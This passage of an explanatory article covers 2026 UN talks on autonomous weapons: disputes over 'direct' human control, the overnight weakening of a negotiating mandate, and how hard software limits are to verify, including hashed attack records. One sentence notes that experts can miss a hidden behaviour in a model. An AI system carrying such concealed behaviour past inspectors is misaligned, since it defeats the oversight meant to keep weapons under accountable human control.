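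Delegates who discussed the September text spoke of "control and human judgment", and several favoured a looser reading in which control need not be direct. In one United Nations transcript, Italy describes the control as direct or indirect. In another, Türkiye says before the adoption that it does not accept a requirement of "constant direct human control". The phrase won broad support partly because it leaves open whether control must be direct.

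Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. France said the report lacked legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system changing its own mission, details of testing, and ways to put accountability into practice. In the milk lorry case, these rules would have brought the tanker figure to somebody's attention.

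### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The experts' work went to a review conference in Geneva in November. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, just over half of its 128 members. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

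ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent machines from killing without human control or accountability.

Russia, which opposes new restrictions, says that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States praised the September text but wanted a longer process, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article, citing Politico, says EU diplomats reported that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. France suggested combining binding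 and non-binding parts.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports confirm the outcome. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the proposal had been reduced to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

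The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report in 2028. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if every member agrees, including Russia and the United States.

Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must now pursue it in another forum. Campaigners did this to secure the 1997 treaty banning landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European countries bordering Russia began to leave in 2025. South Africa and India warned against moving the talks on autonomous weapons because separate forums could produce competing rules. A treaty without the main military powers could still set a standard for its members and for companies based in them, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced weapons.

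### Checking limits in software

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Under New START, an American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors checking a rule that a drone may search for only 20 minutes, or must wait for a person's approval, would have to examine its software, and an army can show them one version and load another after they leave.

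Inspectors could learn more from the code and the training data, but armies fear that a rival would use these to find weaknesses or copy the weapon. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share the code or the data. Even with full access to a model, experts can miss a hidden behaviour.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round some of this secrecy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and decided, and give an international body a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them. If a strike on a milk lorry led to a complaint, investigators could ask for that one record and check whether anyone had edited it since the attack.

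The hash can't show that the record was true when the army made it, or that every attack was recorded. A state could cheat by flying some drones without recording anything. Investigators could check the records against wreckage, though they would learn less from encrypted software. Inspectors could more easily verify limits they can see, such as a ban on certain weapons near cities or a physical switch that blocks firing until a person turns it. These limits cover fewer of the dangers, but a government could accept them without handing its code to a rival.
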